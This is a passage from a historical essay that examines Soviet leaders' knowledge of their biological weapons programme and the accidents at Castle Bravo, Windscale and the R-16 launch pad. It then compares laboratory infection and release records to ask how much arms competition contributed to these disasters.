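Katayev, the Central Committee official, kept thousands of pages of internal documents, which are now at the Hoover Institution in California. They are the best evidence so far of what the leadership was told. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes translations of eight of them. These eight documents were written after Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989 and officials in Moscow began to prepare for difficult questions.

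The earliest document is a draft note of 19 December 1989 about the Sverdlovsk outbreak. It records a high-level decision to keep blaming natural causes, but contains a hint that the military compound might have been connected to the deaths. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent fifteen people a draft resolution proposing slightly more openness. The government would tell the West that it was investigating the accident, and would exchange some information with the United States.

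Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound, and that an exchange of information would contradict the government's claim that it had never had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, called the offending passage "unfortunate ambiguous wording" and removed it. Two Central Committee officials, one of them Katayev, complained that Karpov had "no right to disclose" such information in the first place.

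Yazov may have been lying, or he may have believed his generals. Lying seems more likely, because his second argument was about keeping the official story consistent, and a minister who was confident that nothing had happened would have had less to fear from an exchange. The episode also shows how hard it was to discuss the accident honestly inside the government, since a ministry that suggested looking into it nearly eleven years later was apologising for its wording within a week.

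On 14 May the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest, saying they had information about a large secret programme. Gorbachev asked for an explanation, and the next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent a three-page letter of explanation to him and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze.

Zaikov acknowledged to Gorbachev that by 1985 the Defence Ministry had a range of biological weapons and the means to use them. But Hoffman calls Zaikov's account of the programme's history "very selective" and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to the world, to each other and even to the president. CISSM also finds disinformation in the letter, and notes that Zaikov said the United States was doing the same kind of work. Managers had told their junior scientists the same story to justify the programme, and Zaikov now presented it to Gorbachev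 as fact.

Zaikov's letter was misleading, but it told Gorbachev and Shevardnadze enough that they could not plead ignorance. Two days after Zaikov wrote it, Shevardnadze took the American secretary of state, James Baker, to a monastery in Zagorsk, a town that also had one of the Defence Ministry's biological institutes. Baker recalled that when he raised the biological programme in the car, Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be so but would check. In June Gorbachev told Margaret Thatcher that the country apparently had facilities in this field, "but not quite in this direction".

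At the end of July officials met in Zaikov's office to draft a fuller reply for Shevardnadze to give Baker. Their talking points, headed *Biological weapons*, included the statement "We have no biological weapons", an offer of visits to any biological site on an American list, and an invitation for American scientists to work there. The drafters must have thought they could clean up or disguise the laboratories well enough to deceive specialists. Shevardnadze hinted in his memoirs that he had misled Baker, and added that "lying is always unproductive".

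Karpov seems to have known that the Soviet reply to the Western protest was false. Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission had drafted the reply, and Alibek brought it to him that spring. According to CISSM, Karpov told Alibek, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

### Gorbachev's earlier role and Alibek's evidence

Gorbachev had led the country for five years before Zaikov's letter. Hoffman writes that his role in the biological programme during those years "is not clear", but Alibek claims that in the winter of 1987 Gorbachev approved a five-year plan, costing about a billion dollars, to develop new weapons and build new production plants. Smithson repeats this as fact, but she appears to be relying on Alibek.

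Alibek's evidence is strongest on what he managed or saw. Other sources often support what he says about laboratories, managers and accidents, as Vector's spokeswoman did in the case of Ustinov. The CIA and the Pentagon thought he exaggerated how much the programme could produce, but Western specialists who later visited the Stepnogorsk plant, which he had once run, found its capacity astonishing. His account also incriminates him, which makes it more credible.

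Alibek is less reliable about events he only heard of. He got the date of the Sverdlovsk leak wrong. He has also said that the Soviet Union prepared intercontinental missiles to carry biological weapons, but Leitenberg found no evidence that it ever had such a warhead. CISSM adds that Alibek did not mention this in his debriefings after he defected in 1992, and that American intelligence does not believe it. Because he made this dramatic claim only later, when he had a public audience, it deserves more suspicion than what he said at the start.

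The five-year plan falls between these two kinds of evidence. As a senior manager, Alibek would have known what money and orders Biopreparat received. But he was not cleared to follow the leadership's deliberations, so he was badly placed to know what Gorbachev had read or understood before signing.

The Politburo's discussions make it more plausible that Gorbachev signed a plan to develop new biological weapons. Leitenberg found that these discussions began in November 1986, when negotiations over chemical weapons raised the prospect of foreign inspectors. The proposal was to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme, and leaders who intended to keep it might well have approved a plan to modernise it. Gorbachev chaired the Politburo, so he almost certainly knew well before 1990 that the weapons existed, but no published document shows his signature on a plan to develop new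 ones.

The same discussions show how little Gorbachev's orders could achieve. The Politburo set a deadline of about eighteen months for the destruction, but the Defence Ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, and the work apparently did not start until late 1989. CISSM lists Gorbachev among only four people who "know everything", with Yazov, Zaikov and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB. That is hard to believe if, as Leitenberg also says, military officials habitually lied to him.

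Hoffman suggests several reasons why Gorbachev did not shut the programme down. He may not have known the details, or he may have believed that the Americans had a programme too. The military promised to close it and did not. After 1989 he was losing power, and he cared more about nuclear weapons. Leitenberg considers the most important reason to be Gorbachev's political weakness in 1990 and 1991, when he faced food shortages and republics demanding independence and had turned to hardliners for support. That weakness explains why he avoided a fight with the generals in those years, but not why he had let them miss their deadlines when he was stronger.

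Gorbachev therefore knowingly accepted a violation of the treaty, though his officials hid its full extent from him. It is less clear whether he understood the physical danger. The eight documents are about what to admit to foreigners, and as Hoffman describes them, none considers how likely another leak was or what the laboratories had done to prevent one. They mention the accident at Sverdlovsk only as a diplomatic embarrassment.

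### Pasechnik and the first visits

Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he said he had long been unaware that his work broke the treaty, and had repeatedly tried to move some of the research to civilian purposes. He grew increasingly distressed by the programme and defected in October 1989 while at a scientific conference abroad. He had reason to play down his own part, but his account of trying to change the work from inside fits what Smithson heard from other scientists. Even an institute director apparently could not object effectively without leaving the country.

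Pasechnik's debriefing exposed a programme that tens of thousands of people had kept secret for almost eighteen years. Cross and Carus cite a former head of the US National Intelligence Council who called the failure to assess the programme accurately the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. From the outside, a plant that makes biological weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines, so the programme's managers were right to think that satellites would not expose them. They relied on the KGB to keep their own staff quiet and allowed only a few trusted scientists, including Pasechnik, to travel.

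Western governments kept his information quiet at first. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* of Hoffman's work says that President Bush, for political reasons, did not mention it when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. But from May 1990 to July 1991, Western leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister about it as many as fifteen times. They preferred to settle the matter privately, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev further.

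British and American specialists first visited the Soviet laboratories in January 1991, after long negotiations over the offer Shevardnadze had made to Baker. Their hosts lied to them about what they were seeing, and the visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived. In March Baker told Gorbachev that the Soviet Union had a colossal biological warfare programme, and Gorbachev replied, "Maybe all this is fantasy?"

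## Deadlines and forecasts in nuclear and missile programmes

Soviet leaders left almost no written forecasts of what their biological programme would do, but the people who ran nuclear and missile programmes had to make predictions, because a test needs a predicted yield (the size of the explosion) and a launch needs a date. Four episodes between 1945 and 1960 left enough evidence to compare these predictions with the results.

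### The atomic monopoly

The United States built the first atomic bombs partly because its leaders feared, wrongly, that Germany was close to having one. Some of them then expected the Soviet Union to take longer than it did to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, told the secretary of war in September 1944 that any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had a low opinion of Soviet abilities and thought twenty years more likely. By 1948 the CIA considered mid-1950 the earliest that the Soviet Union could have a bomb, and mid-1953 the most probable date.

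The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. An American weather plane picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific on 3 September. Yet a CIA memorandum dated 20 September repeated the old estimate, presumably because its drafters had not heard about the debris. President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

Groves had counted on a shortage of uranium, since the United States and Britain had bought up most of the high-grade ore they knew of. The Soviet Union found enough at home and in central Europe. It also had help from spies, above all Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and did not confess until 1950. American leaders therefore lacked information about both their own project and their rival's. But Bush and Conant had not known about Fuchs either, and they made a nearly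 correct forecast by asking how hard the work would be for competent scientists. Groves could have reasoned the same way, so misjudgement explains his forecast better than missing information does.

The CIA has a better excuse, because it had very few sources inside the Soviet Union. But knowing so little, it should have given a wider range of dates. The test came about ten months before the earliest date it had thought possible.

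### The hurry for a hydrogen bomb

The end of the monopoly strengthened the Americans who wanted a hydrogen bomb. Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013) gives the fullest account of what followed. They wrote it for the Defense Department, one of them as a scientist at Los Alamos, and they mostly defend the people who ran the tests, so their criticisms deserve particular attention.

Truman approved faster work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. The first full-scale test, code-named Mike, took place in the Marshall Islands in November 1952 and released energy equal to 10.4 million tons of TNT. But the device weighed 36 tonnes and filled a three-storey building. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a much less powerful device that a bomber could carry. The American government responded with an Emergency Capability Program to produce a deliverable weapon as soon as possible, and reorganised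 its next series of tests, Operation Castle, around that goal. Some people in Washington thought the future of the free world might depend on the first of these tests, Bravo.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test, at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, yielded 15 megatons. Its planners had expected about 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents. The designers had underestimated how much one of the reactions in the fuel would add to the explosion.

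Before the Castle Bravo test, the scientists recognised that the yield might far exceed their best estimate of 6 megatons. On 18 February Los Alamos sent the test's scientific leaders an upper limit of about 15 megatons, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already told his staff in December to plan for an even larger explosion when deciding how far away to keep people and aircraft. These documents do not support *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013), which treats 6 megatons as the highest yield that anyone predicted. The actual yield was two and a half times the best estimate, but the scientists' precautions against the blast worked.

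Their forecast of the fallout, the radioactive debris that drops from the cloud, was much less accurate. After the Mike test, monitors could account for only about 5 per cent of the debris. Many planners concluded that the rest had stayed in the upper atmosphere, where it would spread out and lose most of its radioactivity before coming down. Wellerstein's simpler explanation is that the fallout went unmeasured because it blew over the open sea, while the monitoring seems to have taken place only on islands.

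The staff weather officer, Elbert Pate, was so confident in this theory that he suggested paying less attention to the wind. His superiors refused and added several safety margins. They allowed for twelve hours of significant fallout where past experience suggested six, and for finer particles that would drift further. But they applied these margins to a column of debris 24 kilometres wide. The real cloud spread to about 160 kilometres and dropped heavy fragments of coral from its top. The margins could not make up for such a large error in the basic model of the cloud.

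The planners of the Castle tests had warnings about fallout. Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled the cloud from the Mike test, reported possible fallout from the top of the cloud in July 1953. Thomas Shipman, head of the health division at Los Alamos, wrote that year that there could never be "any positive assurance" that no fallout would land on inhabited islands. Before Mike, the Navy had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. The planners wanted to avoid such evacuations for Castle, partly because the services' budgets had shrunk and partly because the danger they had feared before Mike now looked unrealistic.

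A warning often quoted against the test's planners was given only after the test. Norair Lulejian, an Air Force officer, said that scaling up the fallout from a small explosion in Nevada would have shown the danger. Kunkle and Ristvet found that Navy scientists had made this kind of calculation months before the test, and that it had put the inhabited atolls well outside the dangerous area.

### The decision to fire

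At midnight before the test, the commander, Major General Percy Clarkson, and the scientific director, Alvin Graves, heard the final weather forecast. The winds at around 3,000 metres were light and variable, so the forecasters assumed the worst case, a steady wind towards the east that would carry some of the debris towards the atolls of Rongelap and Rongerik. They calculated that the debris would take 12 to 15 hours to arrive. *The Bravo Accident* explains that they expected its radioactivity to have fallen to safe levels by then. Two hours before the test, the forecast had not changed, and Clarkson confirmed the order to fire at 6.45 am.

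The schedule delayed the shot and does not seem to have pushed them into firing in bad weather. The equipment was ready by 27 February, when the winds were slightly better, but Clarkson had orders not to fire before 1 March. Graves complained afterwards that he would rather prepare the shots early and fire when the weather was suitable. Even so, Kunkle and Ristvet rate 1 March as one of the two best days of the month.

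The rush to build a weapon probably mattered more in the choice of site. The scientists needed elaborate measurements to turn the experiment into a usable bomb, and their instruments had to stand on solid ground, so they fired Bravo on a coral reef. Wellerstein calls this about the worst possible surface for fallout, because coral shatters easily into pieces heavy enough to fall quickly. The planners had developed a way to fire from barges in the lagoon, partly to reduce local fallout, and used it for four of the other tests.

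### Who the fallout reached

Later that morning, pale dust began to fall on Rongelap, about 180 kilometres from the explosion. Nobody had given the islanders instructions about fallout, but Jabwe, the island's health practitioner, closed the wells and cisterns and told people not to drink the water.

The table compares the estimated radiation doses with the limit of 3.9 roentgens for the task force's own staff. All figures come from Kunkle and Ristvet.

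| Atoll | People | Evacuated | Estimated dose (roentgens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongerik | 28 American servicemen | 2 March | 78 |
| Rongelap | 64 islanders | 3 March | 130 |
| Ailinginae | 18 islanders on a fishing trip | 3 March | 80 |
| Utirik | 154 islanders | 4 March | 17 |
| Ailuk | about 400 islanders | never | 13 |

Many of the people from Rongelap had nausea or burning skin and eyes. Over the next few weeks some of them lost hair and developed radiation burns, and their blood counts fell. The children suffered most in the long run. In 1957 the government let the islanders go home, although in 1954 its doctors had advised against exposing them to any more radiation for at least twelve years.

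Better communication would have spared them much of this dose. On the afternoon of the test an automatic monitor on Rongerik went off its scale, but the servicemen there had not been trained to read it. Headquarters doubted the instrument because an aircraft that should have passed near the atoll had reported nothing, but the crew had changed course and never went there. That evening Clarkson's staff ordered two aircraft to survey the islands, but the orders sat in the ship's radio room for about twelve hours.

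The fallout also covered a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was carrying 23 men about 140 kilometres from the explosion. It was outside the official danger area, which the United States had drawn to keep out spies, and search aircraft had failed to spot it. The Americans learned two weeks later what had happened, after the sick men had sailed home, and then made the danger area ten times larger. The National Security Archive gives the crew's exposure as 290 roentgens. Aikichi Kuboyama, the radio operator, died in September. American doctors blamed the Japanese treatment, which included more than seventy transfusions of blood and plasma, but he needed treatment only because the test had exposed him to fallout.

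Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that the wind had shifted unexpectedly. The forecasters objected with good reason, since the important high-level winds were only about ten degrees off the forecast. Strauss's explanation made the accident sound like bad luck, but the government's experts had misunderstood how fallout worked.

Misjudgement best explains the accident itself. Kunkle and Ristvet, like Wellerstein, reject the claim that the government exposed the islanders deliberately, but Wellerstein still thinks the government could have avoided the disaster, which he attributes to "hubris and incompetence". That seems a fair judgement of the fallout forecast, because the planners knew that they had never found most of Mike's debris and still left people on the nearby islands.

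At Ailuk, by contrast, the commanders knew roughly what dose the people would receive and that it exceeded the limit for their own staff. They also had two ships that could have taken everyone away. They decided that the dose would do no medical harm. Evacuation had dangers too, as they soon saw at Utirik, where the surf nearly overturned two rafts full of people. The commanders knowingly accepted the risk to the islanders, but competition with the Soviet Union does not explain that choice, since the test was already over.

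### Windscale

Britain built two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs. It had lost access to American research in 1946, when Congress ended the wartime partnership, and its leaders wanted a bomb of their own and a new agreement with the United States.

The reactors' most successful safeguard was a set of filters added to the design after construction had begun. Fans blew air through the core and out of tall chimneys, and the physicist Sir John Cockcroft insisted on filters to catch radioactive dust. The engineers objected to the cost and delay. Because the chimneys were already going up, they had to put the filters at the top, and the bulky structures became known as Cockcroft's Follies.

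In 1954 the British government decided to build a hydrogen bomb. By 1957 it feared that an international ban on testing would come into force before Britain had shown it could make one. Britain was therefore racing to beat the ban more than to beat a rival country. Its scientists needed the Windscale reactors to produce tritium as well as plutonium, and Daxue Sun writes that the staff delivered large quantities of tritium on a very tight schedule. The first tests that summer did not produce a true hydrogen bomb, but the government let the newspapers report that they had. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wanted another test as soon as possible. Sun describes reactors at breaking point, a warning of impending disaster, and nobody in a position to refuse.

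Sun also suggests that the reactors became unpredictable because they had to do work they were not designed for, though this can only be part of the explanation. The graphite in the core stored energy as the reactor ran, and could release it suddenly as heat. The designers had not planned for this, and the first unexpected release came in 1952, before Britain had decided to build a hydrogen bomb. The operators periodically annealed the core, warming it so that the energy would escape gradually. They later ran the reactor for longer between anneals, which interrupted production less often but let more energy build up.

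The ninth anneal began on 7 October 1957. The next day the operators thought the core was cooling too soon and heated it again. Their instruments were not in the hottest places, so they could not see that parts of the core were already dangerously hot. On 10 October workers looked inside and saw fuel glowing red. They pushed out what fuel they could and tried carbon dioxide without success. On the morning of 11 October they used water, knowing that it might cause an explosion. The fire went out after they also shut off the air.

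Cockcroft's filters caught much of the radioactive dust but let through a great deal of iodine, which collects in milk and then in the thyroid gland. The authorities banned milk from an area of 500 square kilometres. Later studies estimated that the fire might eventually cause up to about 100 deaths from cancer, too few to detect among other cancer deaths.

### The inquiry Macmillan withheld

Sir William Penney led the official inquiry. His committee interviewed 37 people at Windscale between 17 and 25 October and examined 73 technical exhibits, according to the summary of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The committee concluded that the second heating probably caused the fire because the operators applied it too soon and too quickly. It also found that they had too few instruments and no proper manual for the procedure.

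Penney was an able scientist, but he was not independent. He led the team designing the hydrogen bomb, which depended on Windscale's tritium, and his next test was due within weeks. An outsider might have asked more insistently whether the bomb programme had pushed the reactors too hard. Lorna Arnold, a historian who later studied the official papers on the accident, called her chapter on its causes "an Accident Waiting to Happen". According to Nuclear Engineering International, she nevertheless concluded that the precise cause was still unclear. The first cartridge to fail may have held uranium, or it may have been one used to make tritium, in which case the hydrogen bomb programme had contributed directly to the fire.

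Macmillan refused to publish Penney's report. He was close to restoring nuclear cooperation with the United States and feared that the accident would help the Americans who opposed it, Arnold told Times Higher Education in *No stranger to fall-out*. Macmillan praised Penney's honesty in his diary but worried about how Congress would react. In November the government released an edited account that put much of the blame on the operators' judgement. The full report remained secret until 1988, according to IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*. Moscow was even more secretive about an explosion of nuclear waste in the Urals that September, and did not officially acknowledge it until 1989.

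At Windscale, misjudgement and missing information are hard to separate. The operators probably would not have heated the core a second time if they had known how hot it was, so they did not knowingly accept the risk of a fire. But their managers knew that the reactors had surprised them before, and still relied on instruments that could not show what was happening in the hottest parts. Macmillan, by contrast, had read an honest account of the failure, and he suppressed it because he thought an alliance with the leading nuclear power mattered more than being candid with the public.

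### The R-16 explosion

By 1960 the Soviet Union had a missile that could reach the United States, but its crews needed more than 20 hours to prepare one for launch. American missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey could reach the European part of the Soviet Union much faster. Soviet leaders therefore wanted a quicker replacement as soon as possible, according to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute. Many Americans, meanwhile, worried about a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist. Mikhail Yangel's bureau designed the replacement, the R-16.

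The R-16 missile's first launch was due in July 1961, and work was ahead of schedule. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the missile forces commander overseeing the tests, then promised a launch by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* summarises this account from the memoirs of the rocket engineer Boris Chertok. Chertok worked for Sergei Korolev, whose missile Yangel's R-16 was meant to replace, so he may have been quick to find fault with the project. But the explosion happened two weeks before the anniversary and more than eight months before the original launch date, which supports his claim that the managers were rushing.

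On 23 October crews at the Baikonur launch site fuelled the missile, and faults soon appeared. The normal procedure was to drain the tanks before repairs, but that would have taken a long time, so the managers decided to repair the missile on the pad with the fuel still inside. Exhausted workers took other shortcuts.

The officials in charge were supposed to watch the launch from a site 800 metres away. On 24 October, after another half-hour delay, Nedelin had himself driven to the pad to see what was happening. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reports that, according to witnesses, he took at least two calls from the Kremlin that day asking when the missile would fly. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, may have been one of the callers. Nedelin sat down near the missile while the work continued. Junior people would have found it hard to insist on the safety rules, or even to leave,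 when the most senior officer present was ignoring them.

About 250 people were near the missile that evening when a series of errors, including a wrongly set switch, ignited the second-stage engine. Its flame burned through the full tanks below. Nedelin died, but Yangel survived because he had gone to a shelter for a cigarette.

Nobody knows exactly how many others were killed. Wikipedia's *Nedelin catastrophe* lists several official figures. The government once gave the total as 54, while a state commission in 1994 counted 78, including four people who died later in hospital. In 2010 the Russian space agency gave Chertok's figure of 126 but said the true number could be anywhere from 60 to 150. The commission's count is the most specific, but the range better reflects the uncertainty.

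The managers may have underestimated the danger rather than knowingly accepted it, even though they deliberately broke a safety rule to save time. Nedelin's choice of seat suggests that he did underestimate it. A commander who expected an explosion might order others to take the risk, but he would gain nothing by sitting beside the missile himself. Letting people with no work to do stay on the pad did not save time either. According to Wikipedia, investigators later found that most of the people there should have been in bunkers.

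The official commission, headed by Leonid Brezhnev, also decided that the managers had been too confident that the missile was safe and had made hasty decisions without thinking through the consequences. This conclusion fits what the managers did, but it was also convenient for the Kremlin, because the commission blamed several people who were dead and said little about the pressure from above. Khrushchev may not have known about the faults when the calls came. If so, he was pressing for a launch without the information he needed to judge the risk.

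Khrushchev ordered complete secrecy. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials told the other families to give similar explanations. The R-16 flew successfully on 2 February 1961, still months ahead of the original schedule. On 24 October 1963, exactly three years after the explosion, an accident with a different missile also killed people at Baikonur. Russia no longer launches rockets there on that date.

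## Competition compared with other causes of accidents

Marshal Nedelin's crew repaired a fuelled missile because he had promised a launch by an anniversary, so competition clearly contributed to their deaths. Most of the other accidents had several possible causes. The table compares nine of them by the rival that leaders had in mind, how pressure reached the people doing the work, what failed and what leaders believed.

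| Case | Perceived rival | How pressure reached the work | What failed | What leaders believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp Detrick, 1943–69 | Germany and Japan, then the Soviet Union | Sudden expansions in 1943 and the early 1950s | 456 infections and three deaths | Wartime leaders expected deaths. The safety chief hoped to end infections and later admitted he had been too optimistic. |
| Gruinard, 1942–43 | Germany | Officials avoided a search of the beaches to keep the secret | Anthrax reached livestock on the mainland | Researchers trusted the sea as a barrier. Officials later blamed carelessness in private. |
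| *Carella*, 1952 | Soviet Union | Last day of a trial series | A trawler crossed the danger area during a plague test | The captain thought he could turn it away. Ministers then knew the risk and kept quiet. |
| Aralsk, 1971 (cause disputed) | United States | None known | Ten people caught smallpox, possibly after a weapons test | No forecast is known. The head of the KGB reportedly heard the cause. |
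| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | United States | Round-the-clock shifts, but no known order to cut corners | Anthrax escaped, probably through a missing filter | The army housed its own people beside the plant. Officials then hid the cause. |
| Vector, 1988 | United States | Long working hours | A scientist pricked himself with a needle and died | The institute had not prepared for such an infection. |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Soviet Union | Emergency programme for a usable hydrogen bomb | Fallout reached inhabited islands and a fishing boat | Planners expected little local fallout. An official then blamed the wind. |
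| Windscale, 1957 | A coming ban on tests | Tight production schedule | A reactor caught fire | Managers trusted poor instruments. The prime minister withheld the inquiry's report. |
| R-16, 1960 | United States | Promised launch date | An engine ignited on the crowded launch pad | The commander sat near the missile. A commission later found overconfidence. |

Competition clearly contributed to the accident itself only in the R-16 case. It probably contributed, though less directly, at Bikini, Windscale and Camp Detrick. No evidence connects it with the original failure in the other five cases.

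In all nine cases, leaders felt pressed by a rival or a deadline and something went wrong, so the cases cannot show how much competition matters. Rivalry probably explains why governments did so much dangerous work. Finding out whether it also made the work itself more dangerous requires looking at laboratories that had no rival.

### Infections without an arms race

Robert Pike, an American microbiologist, catalogued 3,921 laboratory-acquired infections from the end of the nineteenth century to 1974. Cases from Camp Detrick would make up less than an eighth of the total even if he included all of them. At least 362 came from handling patients' samples or performing autopsies, which is ordinary hospital work.

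Pike's figures, which the National Research Council reproduces, also show that people seldom knew what had gone wrong. Only 18 per cent of the infections followed a recognised accident, such as a spill or a needle injury. For another 41 per cent, the records list no source or show only that the person had worked with the microbe. Wedum's staff at Detrick had also found infections they could not explain. Pike counted infections but not the people at risk, so his survey cannot show whether weapons laboratories were more or less dangerous than hospitals. It does show that many people caught these diseases without any arms race.

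A better explanation for many of the infections is that the hazards were new. The National Research Council notes that the first laboratory infection with a microbe often comes when scientists discover and isolate it. Researchers isolated the yellow fever virus in 1927 and had a vaccine by 1931. In between, 32 laboratory workers caught the disease and five died. They were trying to prevent yellow fever and were not competing with an enemy. The infections stopped once laboratories routinely vaccinated their staff.

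Poor understanding also explains much of what went wrong with the fallout at Bikini and the graphite at Windscale. But competition and new hazards are hard to separate completely, because a government in a hurry reaches unfamiliar hazards sooner and has less time to study each one.

Ordinary human error, from an unrecorded filter to a wrongly set switch, played a part in nearly every case, so it explains little about why some programmes did worse than others. People prick themselves with needles in every kind of laboratory, and 177 of Pike's 703 recognised accidents involved a needle or syringe. Programmes differ in whether a single mistake can kill somebody, which depends on equipment, procedures and managers.

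### American biodefence after 2001

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. In *Dude, Where's My SARS?*, Cossins attributes the attacks to a government biodefence researcher, as the official investigation did. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, had acted alone, and it closed the case in 2010. Ivins had died in 2008, so the evidence was never tested at trial. A National Research Council committee said in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores had come from. If the official finding is right, the attacks were not an accident, but the Army had still failed to keep control because it did not know what one of its own scientists was doing.

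Congress responded with laws in 2002 that regulate "select agents", the microbes and toxins that could pose a severe threat to health. Laboratories must register, and they must report any theft, loss or release. Biodefence research grew quickly, and 1,495 laboratories had registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) by 2010, according to the National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations*. This research is a useful comparison with the weapons programmes because it was also urgent and well funded, but it was defensive and outsiders inspected it.

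Laboratories reported 8 releases in 2004, 21 in 2006, 113 in 2008 and 192 in 2009. A "release" included any incident that led a laboratory to put a worker under medical observation or on preventive treatment, even if nothing left the building. The National Research Council thought that this broad definition and the growth in research might explain at least part of the rise.

CDC officials who studied the reports attributed most of the increase to better outreach and to guidance issued in early 2008, according to CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013). The guidance cannot fully explain the increase, because reports had already more than doubled in 2007. The source of the reports gives a stronger reason to doubt that safety collapsed. In 2009 and 2010, slightly more than half came from unregistered laboratories, mostly diagnostic ones that had come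 across a dangerous microbe while testing samples, and pressure on biodefence researchers would not explain a rise there.

Recorded accident rates can depend heavily on what staff count as an incident. The Army's laboratory recorded incidents on 0.054 per cent of entries to its highest-security rooms in 2010 and on 0.261 per cent in 2011. The rate rose nearly fivefold because staff had started recording tiny holes in the outer layer of their gloves.

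Infections are a better measure than reported releases, since a sick worker is harder to overlook than a spill. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported 639 releases but only 11 infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. About 10,000 people were approved to handle the microbes each year, and the CDC put the rate at registered laboratories at 1.6 infections per 10,000 workers. At Camp Detrick, before a better vaccine arrived in 1959, one form of tularemia alone had infected 57 per 10,000.

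Outside regulation probably explains only part of this improvement. The Army's laboratory had just five infections from 1989 to 2002, mostly before the new laws took effect. Vaccines and better safety cabinets had already made the work safer, and defensive research did not need the large-scale production that had endangered workers at Detrick.

Reports of releases have remained common as the regulated workforce has shrunk. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 230 registered organisations with 8,902 approved workers reported 273 releases in 2024, none of which made anyone ill. The program also says that no worker has died from such work at a regulated laboratory since 2003. It presumably does not count a researcher who died of plague in 2009 after working with a weakened strain.

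Fear of punishment may still lead some organisations to hide incidents. From 2013 to 2015, 201 of 275 registered organisations reported nothing, and the CDC worried that some of them might be more dangerous than those that reported regularly. It asked the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) to investigate. Eight of the 21 organisations surveyed for HHS OIG's *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018) named fear of bad consequences as a possible obstacle to reporting. The inspector general found no evidence that any of the 21 was hiding incidents, but it did not check their answers independently, and an organisation that was hiding incidents would be unlikely to admit it in a government survey.

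### Live anthrax in the post

In May 2015 a private company in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that the Army had certified as dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which supplied killed spores to laboratories developing defences against anthrax. GAO, Congress's audit agency, counted 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. Nobody fell ill, but 31 workers took antibiotics as a precaution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016).

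Dugway had tested all 86 of its batches and issued what the staff called a death certificate for each. When it used a new method to retest the 33 batches it still had, it found live spores in 17. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) explains why Dugway could not have been certain that a batch was dead. A laboratory tests only part of a batch, and proving that no spore had survived would use up the whole batch. Scientists also knew too little about how well the killing process worked and whether damaged spores could recover. Dugway therefore claimed more control than anyone had when it issued the certificates.

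The investigators found no single failure that caused the shipments, but they found a "culture of complacency" going back to at least 2008. Staff sometimes broke the rules, and some had manipulated the documents behind the certificates that customers trusted. After earlier mishaps, managers had blamed outsiders or played down the incidents in reports to headquarters. Senior officers were therefore badly informed about the laboratory.

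One witness told the investigation that Army laboratories were competing for money and so were unwilling to share information. The investigators rejected this because the laboratories mostly did different work, and only Dugway produced material on a large scale for outsiders. Staff cuts and a shortage of money for quality control seemed more important. The Army was investigating itself, but it had no obvious reason to deny rivalry between its laboratories while criticising twelve people for their conduct.

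Outside regulation had not prevented any of this. Inspectors came every two or three years, usually by appointment, and laboratories tidied up and reduced their work before the visits. The inspectors read written procedures and looked at the building but did not examine how Dugway made its samples. The Defense Department's inspector general found that some military laboratories had received irregular inspections or none. Bob Work, the deputy defence secretary, called the shipments "a massive institutional failure", according to CIDRAP News' *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. Camp Detrick, by contrast, had greatly reduced its infections with an internal safety division and no outside regulator. How closely inspectors examine the work seems to matter more than whether they come from outside.

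### Iraq and the Soviet Union

Iraq and the Soviet Union both ran secret programmes in which people were afraid to speak up. Smithson rates Soviet safety as advanced, though accidents still happened, and Iraqi safety as rudimentary to moderate. United Nations inspectors could hardly believe that Iraqis had worked with such agents in buildings without physical barriers to contain them. Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ran the Iraqi programme and told Saddam that workers had been exposed, so Saddam knew of at least some of the danger.

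The Iraqis did take some precautions. Rihab Taha, who led the research, made her scientists practise with harmless substitutes first. But in 1990, the year Iraq invaded Kuwait, Kamal ordered a crash programme to produce weapons, and workers hastily converted civilian plants and existing munitions. The soldiers who later guarded and moved the weapons may not have known that they were biological.

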